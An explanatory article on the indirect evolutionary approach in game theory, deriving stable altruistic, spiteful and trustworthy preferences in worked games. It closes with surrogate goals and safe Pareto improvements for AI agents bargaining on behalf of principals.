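# The Indirect Evolutionary Approach: Preferences as Commitment Devices

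## How a model of evolving preferences is set up and solved

The indirect evolutionary approach models how preferences evolve. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose. People in such a model rationally pursue what they want, even when it differs from what makes them prosper, and over time the preferences of those who prosper become more common. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed the approach in 1992. Alger and Weibull (2018), in their survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, date the name to a 1998 paper by Güth and Hartmut Kliemt. The approach is best known for the result that a preference other people can see may work as a commitment, and may earn its holder more than the plain pursuit of gain would. Researchers have since applied the argument to AI agents, whose goals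 are partly designed.

Güth and Yaari wanted to explain why people return favours and avenge injuries even when doing so leaves them materially worse off. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) considers the hardest case, in which a victim strikes back although it is too late to prevent the harm. Economists usually assume that preferences are fixed and that people care only about their own material outcome, which makes striking back a mistake. Adding a taste for revenge to the assumptions would account for the behaviour, but it would not explain why people without that taste have not replaced those who have it.

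Güth and Yaari used ultimatum bargaining, according to Noeske (2011) in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who knows this offers almost nothing. But Huck and Oechssler (1998) point out in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* that responders in experiments systematically reject positive but unfair offers. Güth and Yaari gave some responders a disposition to reject unfair offers and let proposers see who had it. Those responders earned more money than the others. Rejecting an offer forfeits money, but a proposer who expects a rejection makes a better offer.

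*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) traces the underlying idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 discussed the value of committing oneself to a rule of decision. A commitment device is anything that credibly binds an agent to later behaviour and so changes how others treat it. The same idea appears in economic work on delegation, where the owner of a firm can gain by hiring a manager who pursues something other than profit. In the late 1980s Robert Frank applied it to emotions. A blush after a lie gives the liar away, and Frank argued that such signals stay credible because they belong to automatic bodily reactions. A mutant with conscious control over them could lie undetected, but would also react more slowly to predators. Güth and Yaari turned these observations into a formal model in which dispositions arise through selection, so nobody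 has to adopt one for strategic reasons.

### The steps, worked through on a trust game

A player's subjective preference is whatever that player tries to maximise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that nobody could do better by their own subjective preference if they changed only their own choice. Fitness is the material payoff that determines how fast a preference spreads, regardless of what its holder wants. It can stand for offspring, or equally for wealth or success that other people imitate.

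The biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary stability in 1973 through a thought experiment. Everyone in a very large population has the same preference until a few mutants appear with a different one. The original preference is evolutionarily stable if its holders, the residents, earn strictly more on average than the mutants when the mutants are rare enough. When people meet in random pairs, almost every partner is a resident, so the comparison depends mainly on what a mutant earns against a resident and what residents earn against each other. Meetings with other mutants matter only if those two payoffs are equal.

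A small trust game in Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt's *From Teleology to Evolution* illustrates the whole procedure. Its payoffs, rescaled, are below.

1. Fix the material game, meaning the moves and the fitness that follows from each outcome. The first mover can withhold trust, and then both players earn 1. If the first mover trusts, the second mover can reward the trust, which gives both players 2, or exploit it, which leaves the first mover with 0 and the second mover with 3.
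2. List the possible preferences. Suppose the second mover may have a conscience, a regret of size c that makes exploitation feel worth 3 − c. The regret does not enter fitness. Any c above 1 leads to rewarding and any c below 1 leads to exploiting, so two types are enough: trustworthy and selfish.
3. Say who sees what. Here the first mover sees the second mover's type before deciding.
4. Solve for equilibrium under each combination of preferences, working back from the last move. A selfish second mover would exploit, so the first mover compares 0 with 1 and withholds trust. A trustworthy second mover would reward, so the first mover compares 2 with 1 and trusts.
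5. Compute fitness at each equilibrium, leaving the regret out. A trustworthy second mover earns 2 and a selfish one earns 1.
6. Look for a preference that no mutant can beat. Let chance assign the two roles, so that everyone moves first half the time. In a trustworthy population everyone earns 2. A selfish mutant earns 2 when moving first but only 1 when moving second, an average of 1.5, and dies out. In a selfish population everyone earns 1, and a trustworthy mutant averages 1.5 and spreads.

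A trustworthy second mover could take 3 but settles for 2 because of conscience, and gains because the first mover decides to trust at all. A selfish second mover would like to promise good behaviour but cannot do so credibly. The result depends heavily on the third step, because a selfish second mover whom others mistook for trustworthy would collect the 3.

In older evolutionary game theory, selection acts directly on strategies, and each individual plays a fixed strategy against everyone. Alger and Weibull show that a strategy which is stable in this sense must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Such a population therefore behaves as if its members were deliberately maximising their own material payoff. A mutant strategy changes only what the mutant does, whereas a mutant preference can also change what the residents do, because they see it and adjust. Berninghaus and colleagues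 place the indirect approach between models in which people rationally choose everything, including whether to have a conscience, and models in which blind selection fixes everything. They argue that the choice of model should depend on which process produces the behaviour in question.

The indirect approach also assumes that people adjust their behaviour quickly and preferences change slowly, so play settles into equilibrium before selection has shifted the mix of preferences much.

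### The Bester–Güth game

Trustworthiness in the trust game is all or nothing. To study degrees of concern for others, Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, let preferences vary continuously, and their game has become the standard example. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, give it in a convenient form. Two players each choose a number, which one can think of as effort in a joint venture. If player 1 chooses a₁ and player 2 chooses a₂, player 1's fitness is

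a₁(k·a₂ + m − a₁)

and player 2's fitness is the same expression with the labels swapped. The constant m is positive and measures the basic return on effort. The last term makes effort increasingly costly. The constant k is the externality: it measures how much the other player's effort adds to the return on one's own, or takes away from it if k is negative.

Each player maximises their own fitness plus α times the other's. A player with α = 0 is selfish, a positive α means altruism, and a negative α means spite. Both players know both values of α. Player 1 therefore maximises

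a₁(k·a₂ + m − a₁) + α₁·a₂(k·a₁ + m − a₂).

Setting the derivative with respect to a₁ to zero gives k·a₂ + m − 2a₁ + α₁·k·a₂ = 0, and so player 1's best reply is

a₁ = (m + k(1 + α₁)a₂) / 2.

Player 2 has the matching reply. Each reply is a straight line, and the two lines cross at the equilibrium:

a₁ = m(2 + k(1 + α₁)) / (4 − k²(1 + α₁)(1 + α₂)).

When both players have the same α, this shrinks to a = m / (2 − k(1 + α)).

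The next task is to find the value of α that no mutant can beat. One could substitute the equilibrium actions into the fitness formula and differentiate, but there is a shorter way. Player 2 always answers along the same reply line, so a change in α₁ only moves the pair to a different point on that line. The fittest α₁ is the one that leads to the best point for player 1. At that point, a slightly higher a₁ changes player 1's fitness in two ways that must cancel. The direct change is k·a₂ + m − 2a₁. The indirect change comes through player 2, who responds at the rate k(1 + α₂)/2, and each unit of that response is worth k·a₁ to player 1. So

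(k·a₂ + m − 2a₁) + k·a₁·k(1 + α₂)/2 = 0.

Player 1's own first-order condition fixes the bracket at −α₁·k·a₂. Putting that in and dividing by k leaves

α₁·a₂ = a₁·k(1 + α₂)/2.

A stable preference has to be the best reply to itself. With α₁ = α₂ = α the two actions are equal and drop out, which leaves α = k(1 + α)/2, or

α = k / (2 − k).

The middle form of that result means that the stable weight on the other player's payoff equals the rate at which the other player responds to one's own action. DiGiovanni and colleagues credit Alex Possajennikov with showing in 2000 that this is the only evolutionarily stable weight when k is between −2 and 1 and is not zero.

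When k = 0.5 and m = 1, the stable α is 1/3, so each player values a gain to the other a third as much as an equal gain to themselves. Both choose an action of 0.75 and earn 0.469. Two selfish players would choose 0.667 and earn 0.444. Two players choosing the same action can earn at most 0.5 each, which they do when α = 1 and both choose an action of 1.

A single altruist with α = 1/3 in a selfish population chooses 0.727. The selfish partner observes the altruist's preferences and raises their own action from 0.667 to 0.682. The altruist earns 0.446, slightly more than the 0.444 that selfish players earn from each other. If the partner had stayed at 0.667, as a partner with a fixed strategy would, the altruist would have earned only 0.441. The altruist's extra effort alone would therefore lower their payoff, but the partner's response more than makes up the loss.

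In that meeting the selfish partner earns 0.465 and the altruist earns 0.446. Rare altruists still do better on average than selfish players, because hardly any selfish player meets an altruist and the typical selfish player therefore earns only 0.444. Altruists also do better when they are common, earning 0.469 while a selfish mutant earns 0.465. Both advantages are under one per cent.

Selection also produces much less than full altruism. In a population with α = 1, everyone earns 0.5, but a selfish mutant earns 0.510 and spreads.

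When k is negative, the same algebra produces spiteful preferences. At k = −1 and m = 1, the game describes two firms that choose how much to produce, with a price that falls as total output rises. Harrison and Villena (2008), in *On the Evolution of Reciprocal Behavior*, also read it as two users exploiting a common resource. The stable α is −1/3, so each player would accept a somewhat lower payoff to reduce the other's. The table gives a player's fitness for each combination of selfish and stable preferences.

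| Externality and own preference | Partner is selfish | Partner has the stable preference |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, selfish | 0.444 | 0.465 |
| k = 0.5, altruistic (α = 1/3) | 0.446 | 0.469 |
| k = −1, selfish | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| k = −1, spiteful (α = −1/3) | 0.120 | 0.094 |

A spiteful firm produces more than a selfish one would, and its selfish rival cuts output from 0.333 to 0.3 to keep the price from collapsing. This raises the spiteful firm's earnings from 0.111 to 0.120, so spite spreads. Once both firms are spiteful, they overproduce and earn 0.094 each, but a selfish mutant among spiteful firms would earn only 0.090. If both firms had limited output to 0.25, they would have earned 0.125 each. An evolutionarily stable preference resists invasion, but it can leave everyone worse off than ordinary selfishness would.

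Bester and Güth missed this because they allowed α to range only from 0 to 1. This range excludes spite, so they found selfishness stable whenever k is negative. The list of possible preferences, which is the second step of the procedure, can therefore determine which preferences turn out to be stable.

### What decides between altruism and spite

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel explain in general terms why selfishness is so fragile when preferences are visible. A disposition affects its holder's fitness directly, through the holder's own actions, and indirectly, through the reactions of others. If someone already maximises fitness, a small bias barely lowers it directly, but others' reactions to that bias can raise it by much more. Some small bias in one direction or the other will therefore usually increase fitness. In a companion paper they show that this holds in almost every game and for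 almost every kind of bias.

The direction depends on the product of three signs, all taken at the selfish equilibrium:

- whether a higher action by the other player helps or hurts one's own fitness;
- whether the actions are strategic complements, so that more from one player makes more from the other worthwhile, or strategic substitutes, so that more from one makes less from the other worthwhile;
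- whether the disposition pushes its holder's action up or down.

If the product of the three signs is positive, selection favours a positive amount of the disposition. The rule is simpler when the disposition is concern about the other's payoff. An altruist acts more where action helps the other and less where it hurts, so the third sign always matches the first and the two cancel. That leaves only the second sign, so selection favours altruism when actions are complements and spite when they are substitutes.

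In the Bester–Güth game, a single constant, k, determines both whether each player's action helps the other and whether the actions are complements, so the game cannot show the two effects separately. They can be separated in the case of two neighbours who pay for the upkeep of a shared drain. Each one's spending helps the other but also makes the other's spending less necessary, so the actions are substitutes. A neighbour who visibly does not mind the other's flooded cellar spends less, and the other makes up the difference. The rule therefore implies that selection favours a negative weight on the other's payoff, even though each neighbour's spending helps the other.

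Which disposition survives in the same game depends on which dispositions the model allows. Heifetz and colleagues also let players misjudge m, the basic return on effort, while caring only about themselves. The stable error is k²m / (4 − 2k − k²), which is positive for any nonzero k between −1 and 1. At k = 0.5 and m = 1, players overrate the return by about nine per cent. Players who overrate the return exert more effort than the true return justifies. Their partner responds by doing more if efforts are complements and less if they are substitutes, and either response benefits them.

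Whether actions are complements depends partly on the players' preferences. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, treats complementarity as a property of the game that people with the evolved preferences play. The reply line has slope k(1 + α)/2, so a player spiteful enough to have α below −1 would react in the opposite direction to a selfish one. At the stable values worked out here, 1 + α is positive, so the sign of k determines whether actions are complements.

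The stability test also starts with everyone already holding the stable preference, so it doesn't show how a population would come to hold it. Heifetz and colleagues prove a stronger result for part of the range of k. Suppose a population starts with any mix of preferences that covers every α from −1 to 1, and fitter types grow faster than less fit ones, by whatever process. The population then converges on k/(2 − k), provided that k is strictly between −0.4 and 0.5 and is not zero. The altruism example, with k = 0.5, is at the excluded upper limit of that range, and the spite example, with k = −1, is well below it.

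## How to test whether the stable preference survives weaker assumptions

The formula α = k/(2 − k) assumes that players see each other's preferences and cannot fake them, and that preferences differ only in the weight a player puts on the other's payoff. It also assumes that everyone responds optimally to whomever they meet, and that players are matched at random in a very large population. Economists have relaxed each of these assumptions, and the stable preference usually changes when they do.

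### Hidden preferences

In the trust game, a first mover who cannot tell trustworthy second movers from selfish ones must rely on how common each type is. Trust earns 2 from a trustworthy partner and 0 from a selfish one, so it beats the safe payoff of 1 when more than half of second movers are trustworthy. Above that share, every first mover trusts, and selfish second movers earn 3 while trustworthy ones earn 2. The selfish type therefore spreads until the trustworthy share falls to a half. Below a half, nobody trusts and everybody earns 1, so neither type has an advantage. If first movers occasionally trust by mistake, selfish second movers gain more from the mistakes, and the trustworthy share keeps falling.

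The Bester–Güth game gives a similar result. With k = 0.5 and m = 1, altruists who recognise a selfish mutant reduce their effort from 0.75 to 0.727, which keeps the mutant out. If they cannot recognise the mutant, they stay at 0.75, and the mutant chooses 0.6875 and earns more than they do. Spite fails in the same way at k = −1.

| Population | Residents earn | Visible selfish mutant earns | Hidden selfish mutant earns |
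|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists, k = 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.465 | 0.473 |
| Spiteful firms, k = −1 | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.098 |

Hiding preferences can lower or raise a population's payoffs. The altruists lose their gain over selfish players, who earn 0.444, but the firms avoid a spiteful equilibrium in which they would earn less than the 0.111 that selfish firms earn.

Ely and Yilankaya proved a general version in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*. When preferences are hidden, the overall distribution of play in a stable population must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. If it were not, some action would earn more against the average opponent than people currently earn. A mutant who preferred that action would spread, because opponents could not observe the mutant's preferences and adjust their play.

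This theorem restricts people's behaviour but not their preferences, so a strange preference can survive if it leads to the same actions as selfishness. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) studies the preferences themselves, assuming that fitter types grow faster. It finds that selfish preferences are globally stable in a large set of environments when types are hidden. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) gives a related result that allows for every continuous preference. A selfish population resists any mutant whose preference would lead to different behaviour. A few hidden mutants barely change what a resident expects from a random partner, so they cannot shift the residents' behaviour in their own favour.

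### Every possible preference

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowed every possible ranking of outcomes, including total indifference, in games with a finite number of actions, instead of limiting preferences to weights on the other player's payoff. They describe a population by its mix of preferences and the equilibrium that each pair of types plays. A population is stable if all residents earn the same and no small group of identical mutants can earn more than they do. When preferences are visible, residents keep playing the same way against each other after mutants arrive, and the mutants must not earn more than the residents in any equilibrium that might follow.

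This definition is weaker than evolutionary stability because it allows mutants to do as well as the residents. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, explain that no population could pass the stricter test when every preference is possible, because there would always be a mutant with slightly different preferences who behaves exactly as the residents do.

Dekel and colleagues reached these conclusions:

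- If players always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. That is, no other strategy would give both players more fitness if both adopted it.
- If players never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Every strict Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who changed their action would lose by it, is stable.
- If observability is very close to one, efficiency is still necessary, and if it is very close to zero, Nash equilibrium is still necessary, at least for outcomes in which nobody randomises. But an inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable when observability is zero may become unstable as soon as observability is positive, however small.

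The argument for efficiency uses the secret handshake, a device Arthur Robson introduced in 1990. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how it works. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they earn 3 each, and if both defect, they earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so selfish players all defect and earn 1.

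A few mutants who are indifferent between all outcomes can destabilize universal defection. Any action is a best reply for them, so in one possible equilibrium they defect against residents and cooperate with each other. They then earn 1 against residents, the same as residents earn, and 3 against each other. They average more than residents however rare they are. If they make up one per cent of the population, for example, they average 1.02 and residents average 1.

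A mutant that is indifferent among all outcomes can also undermine both stable values of α in the Bester–Güth game. Against altruists with k = 0.5, it can choose 0.75 and match their payoff. With other mutants, it can choose 1 and earn 0.5 instead of 0.469. Among spiteful firms, it can produce 0.375 against residents and 0.25 against its own kind, where it earns 0.125 instead of 0.094. This is consistent with Possajennikov's proof that these values are uniquely stable, because his mutants differ only in the weight they put on the other's payoff, which rules out total indifference. Full altruism, with α = 1, is already efficient, so indifferent mutants cannot do better among themselves. But a visible selfish mutant can invade full altruists with k = 0.5, so no value of α survives both kinds of mutant.

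Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can survive both if players have a more discriminating preference. Players with the preference that Heller and Mohlin use in a proof are content to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate, but prefer to defect if there is any chance that the partner will defect. In such a population, everyone defects against a visible selfish mutant, who earns 1, while the residents earn 3 from each other.

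Mutants who cooperate with each other can outperform selfish residents even if players rarely observe each other's preferences. If each player independently sees the partner's preference one time in ten, and indifferent mutants cooperate only when they see that the partner is also a mutant, they still earn 1 against selfish residents. With each other they average 1.29, because even one-sided cooperation raises the pair's total from 2 to 5. But the observations must be reliable when they occur. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) showed that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria are stable again, no matter how often players receive it. A mutant who cooperated in response to such a signal would mostly be cooperating with residents who defect.

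### Faked preferences

If a visible preference brings better treatment, people can gain by pretending to have it. Larry Samuelson objected in 2001 that someone could signal a preference for cooperation, collect the benefits and then defect on those who cooperate. Huck and Oechssler made the same point about ultimatum bargaining, where every responder would like to appear vengeful. Frank replied that blushes and similar signals are hard to control. But Robson and Samuelson (2011), quoted by Heller and Mohlin, answered that these signals and their link to emotions are themselves products of evolution, and that mimicry is common among animals. They considered the indirect approach incomplete until a model covers the evolution of preferences, signals and reactions to signals together.

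Heller and Mohlin's model partly relaxes the assumption that people see each other's preferences. Each person has a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one deceives the other with some probability. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preference and can make the victim believe anything about the deceiver's next action. The victim then responds optimally to this false belief. If the deception fails, or if the two are equally sophisticated, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

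Heller and Mohlin proved that even when deception is easy, in almost every game, every stable population plays efficiently in all matches. The handshake still works among equals because mutants as sophisticated as the cleverest residents can copy those residents against everyone else and do better when matched with each other.

Efficiency is no longer enough for stability, though. An efficient outcome is stable if the most a player could gain by deviating from it is no larger than the effective cost of deception, provided that the game includes an action that can hold a deviator below the efficient payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the largest gain is 5 − 3 = 2, and defection is such an action. Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the fitness cost of extra sophistication divided by the probability that it fools an unsophisticated opponent, taken at the level of sophistication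 where this ratio is lowest.

Suppose only one level of extra sophistication is useful, and it costs 0.5. If it deceives ordinary cooperators one time in five, the effective cost is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and cooperation is stable. A deceiver earns 5 when the deception works and 3 otherwise, which averages 2.9 after the cost, compared with 3 for cooperators. If the deception works two times in five, the effective cost falls to 1.25 and the deceiver averages 3.3. Cooperation is then unstable, and because only efficient outcomes can be stable, no stable state exists. In the stable case, nobody invests in deception because extra sophistication brings no benefit when everyone cooperates.

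These results answer the mimicry objection only if equally sophisticated people see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin stress how much depends on that assumption. If everyone could conceal their preferences from everyone else, the hidden case would apply again.

### Agents that ignore what they see

A visible preference brings a commitment advantage only if others respond to it. With k = −1, a spiteful firm whose selfish rival kept producing 0.333 instead of cutting its output would earn 0.108, less than the 0.111 each firm earns when both are selfish. A player can therefore benefit from committing to an action and ignoring the other side's preferences.

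DiGiovanni and colleagues added to the model agents that always play a fixed action, alongside the original agents, which optimise according to α. Both the fixed action and α are visible. With these agents added, no strategy is evolutionarily stable. The previously stable α meets only the weaker condition that no mutant can beat it, and an agent that always plays the selfish equilibrium action also meets this condition.

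An agent who always chooses 0.75, for example, ties with the altruists with k = 0.5. The altruists treat this agent as they would another altruist, and it earns the same 0.469, so such agents can accumulate by chance. But these agents do not reduce their effort when they meet a selfish player, so once they make up about half the population, a selfish mutant earns more than either type.

Penalising computation breaks the tie between agents with a fixed action and optimisers, because only optimisers have to compute a reply to each opponent. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in a single game even a tiny penalty for optimising leaves only one stable strategy, which is to play the selfish equilibrium action every time. Across many games, optimisers may have the advantage because they can apply one α to every game instead of learning a separate action for each.

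The researchers tested this with simulations of ten agents over 30 rounds. In each round, an agent usually adopted the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population but occasionally switched to a random strategy. The agents played two versions of the Bester–Güth game with different values of k. Optimising carried a penalty of 0.00001, and each distinct parameter, whether an α or a fixed action, carried a further penalty that the researchers varied.

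In one set of runs, agents spent half their time in a game with almost no externality (k = 0.001) and half in a game where k ranged from −0.9 to 0.9, with a penalty of 0.001 for each parameter. Altruism evolved when the second game's externality was clearly positive and spite when it was clearly negative, and both grew with the size of the externality. When k in that game was within 0.1 of zero, optimisers evolved to be roughly selfish, except at −0.01, where agents with a single fixed action took over.

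The mix of games also affected which preferences evolved. When the population split its time equally between games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5, it became somewhat altruistic. When the two games had k = −0.75 and k = 0.05, spite evolved at close to its full strength once about a tenth of the games were the harmful kind (k = −0.75), and making those games more common hardly changed it. The same held for altruism with the signs reversed. So a disposition may reflect a minority of situations in which the stakes of influencing others are high.

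DiGiovanni and colleagues also varied the penalty per parameter from 0 to 0.002 in the games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5. With no penalty, most populations played the selfish equilibrium. At 0.0015, all of them converged on optimisers that put positive or negative weight on the other player's payoff. This produced the highest total payoffs in the experiment when up to 70 per cent of games had negative externalities, but nearly the lowest when 90 per cent did. At intermediate penalties, the population cycled between selfish optimisers and agents with fixed actions.

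The simulations show that complexity costs can restore altruism and spite, but they don't show that real costs are the right size. The researchers set the cost per parameter at about the smallest value that reliably produced optimisers, which was 100 to 200 times the cost of optimising. They acknowledge that this may look unrealistically large, but argue that learning to optimise is a one-off cost, while learning and recognising the right habit for each situation is a recurring one.

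Complexity may also block the secret handshake. A handshaking mutant has to switch between equilibria depending on whom it meets, and DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this is more demanding than ordinary optimising. If so, the mutant cannot even match the payoff of residents who play a fixed selfish action. They prove this for a single game and conjecture that something similar holds across many games.

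### Who meets whom, and how often

Non-selfish preferences can also spread without anyone seeing them, if their holders tend to meet each other. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, assume hidden preferences and let r be the probability that a rare mutant meets another mutant. Random matching in a large population means r = 0. Relatives who interact with each other, or people who stay near where they grew up, have a higher r. The stable preference is then a mixture:

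(1 − r) × own fitness + r × the fitness one would have if the other person acted the same way.

Alger and Weibull call someone with this preference *Homo moralis* because the last term resembles Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The preference is stable because a mutant's partner is, with probability r, another mutant who actually does the same.

In the Bester–Güth game, people who put weight r on the other player's payoff choose m/(2 − (1 + r)k), as Alger shows. With m = 1, r = 1/3 and k = 0.5, they choose 0.75, as the altruists did when their preferences were visible. If k is −1 instead, firms produce 0.3 and earn 0.120 each, more than selfish firms do. Assortative matching therefore favours restraint in this case, whereas observability favours spite. When both are present, Alger and Weibull found that the stable α lies above r if actions are complements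 and below r if they are substitutes.

People may also choose their partners. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026), any two people who would both rather be with each other leave their current partners. Plain selfishness can lose because it may lead to inefficient play. Caring equally about both payoffs can also lose, because such a person may accept a very unequal division. The paper identifies two kinds of preference that, when types are visible, always earn at least as much as any rival, whatever their shares of the population. A "morally constrained selfish" person values their own payoff, but only when the pair's total is as large as possible. A "parochial efficient" person values the pair's total, but only with a partner of the same type.

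Only the parochial kind keeps its guarantee when types are hidden and people choose partners by visible labels. A morally constrained selfish person who proposes a new partnership risks attracting someone of another type who plays differently, so they may stay in a bad match. Parochial people get nothing from outsiders anyway, so this risk does not deter them from looking for their own kind. They end up sorted by label and playing efficiently. The result assumes that people correctly know which types carry each label and that finding a new partner does not lower anyone's payoff.

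Huck and Oechssler found another way for vengeful preferences to survive, in small populations playing a simplified ultimatum game with hidden types. The proposer has a sum of 2 and offers either half or a small amount e. A vengeful responder rejects the small offer, which costs the responder e and the proposer 2 − e. Vengeful people have a small advantage when proposing, because they never face their own rejections and everyone else might. In a population of 11 where everyone makes unfair offers and e = 0.1, the vengeful type loses 0.05 per game by rejecting and gains 0.095 from this advantage. The gain exceeds the loss whenever the population is smaller than 2/e, here 20. Vengeful types then spread until proposers find it safer to offer an equal split. Huck and Oechssler extend this result to large populations whose members interact only within groups smaller than 2/e.

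Repeated meetings can partly substitute for seeing what someone wants. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated players who adjust their strategies by trial and error. Selfish learners keep any change that raises their own payoff. The alternative learners try to raise the pair's total when the two earn similar amounts, and to narrow the gap when they do not. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player can give up 1 to give the other 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6 per cent of runs. Replacing one of them with an alternative learner led to cooperation in most runs. The alternative learner comes to cooperate conditionally, so the selfish partner earns more by cooperating and only has to notice which strategies raise its own payoff. When learning rules evolved much more slowly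 than strategies, as the indirect approach assumes preferences do, selfish learning was unstable in most of the classic games. When the two evolved at a similar pace, selection favoured selfish learning.

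## Giving an AI agent a surrogate goal to deflect threats

In the models so far, selection determines which preferences people have. An AI agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, can instead choose the agent's goals directly, and may want to include one that the principal does not share. A surrogate goal is an extra goal of this kind, meant to make others aim their threats at something the principal does not care about.

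Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between powerful AI systems. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea.

### A threat to burn money

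*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a business owner, Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she has wasted her money and Bob's business suffers. But suppose Bob has told his agent to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds her spending $100 on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, and if the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

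This works under three conditions:

- Carrying out the new threat costs Alice as much as carrying out the old one. If burning a single dollar frightened the agent as much as $100 of adverts, threats would become cheap and Alice would make more of them.
- The agent gives the two threats equal weight, so it is as likely to give in to one as to the other.
- Alice believes that the agent really has the goal.

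For example, suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and bring Alice $200, while the adverts would cost Bob $300 in lost business. Suppose also that the agent gives in to the advert threat 80 per cent of the time, and that Alice always carries out a threat that fails.

| Alice's threat and the agent's response | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 of adverts; agent gives in 80% of the time | $140 | $220 |
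| Burning $100; agent gives in 80% of the time | $140 | $160 |
| Burning $95; agent gives in 80% of the time | $141 | $160 |
| Burning $100; agent gives in 50% of the time | $50 | $100 |

With a surrogate goal of equal weight, Bob saves $60 on average and Alice loses nothing. Bob would save more if his agent resisted the burning threat, but Alice would then go back to the adverts.

Alice's choice depends heavily on whether she believes the agent's surrogate goal is real. Suppose she sees a 10 per cent chance that the agent is only pretending and would ignore the burning. Her chance of success falls from 80 to 72 per cent, and burning would have to cost her about $14 or less to be at least as attractive as the adverts. If she is less than 87.5 per cent confident that the goal is real, she prefers the adverts even if the burning threat costs her nothing.

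Like a surrogate goal, an evolved commitment depends on a visible preference that differs from a true interest. But the vengeful responders in Güth and Yaari's bargaining game gained at the proposer's expense. The nearest equivalent for Bob would be an agent committed never to give in to threats. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this commitment harms Alice, while a surrogate goal does not. The surrogate goal leaves the agent's concessions unchanged and affects only what happens when it refuses. Bob also doesn't have to work out how likely Alice is to threaten him, as he would if he wanted to buy her off.

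The two ideas have a similar structure, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not cite Güth and Yaari. Both lines of work draw on Schelling.

### Choosing one's own preferences

The economist Amartya Sen in 1974 and the sociologist Werner Raub in 1990 had already considered people who adopt new preferences to commit themselves. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss this work in an appendix to *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the same payoffs as before.

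Each player sends a representative and can give it what Raub called Assurance Game preferences. A representative with these preferences wants to cooperate if the other cooperates and defect if the other defects, and it prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For instance, it might value exploiting a cooperator at 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation. If both representatives have these preferences and can see that they do, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, but both sides prefer mutual cooperation. If only one representative has them, the other defects, the first responds by defecting, and each player earns 1 as before. A player therefore loses nothing by adopting the preferences and gains if the other player adopts them too.

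Giving an AI agent a surrogate goal is very close to the indirect evolutionary approach, except that the players choose the preferences. Selection could also favour surrogate goals, for the same reason that it favours mutants with a secret handshake.

Oesterheld and Conitzer see two differences between Raub's model and their own work. In Raub's model, the new preference is itself the commitment to cooperate, whereas they assume the players have some other way to bind themselves. Raub also assumes that everyone knows how the original game would end. Bob, by contrast, doesn't know whether his agent will give in to Alice, and a surrogate goal is useful because he doesn't need to know.

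### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. If both demand it with armies, they fight a devastating war. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each is better off armed whatever the other does. The parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions and cannot predict what the commissions will do.

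The parliaments can instead agree to instruct each commission to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were a war. The table uses illustrative payoffs, with Aliceland's first. In addition, an unarmed country that faces an armed one gets −10, and the armed one gets 5.

| Who demands the desert | Countries' payoffs, both armed | Countries' payoffs, both unarmed | Payoffs the commissions pursue when unarmed |
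|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5, −5 | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves no principal worse off than under the default, however the representatives would have played. Their proof requires two assumptions.

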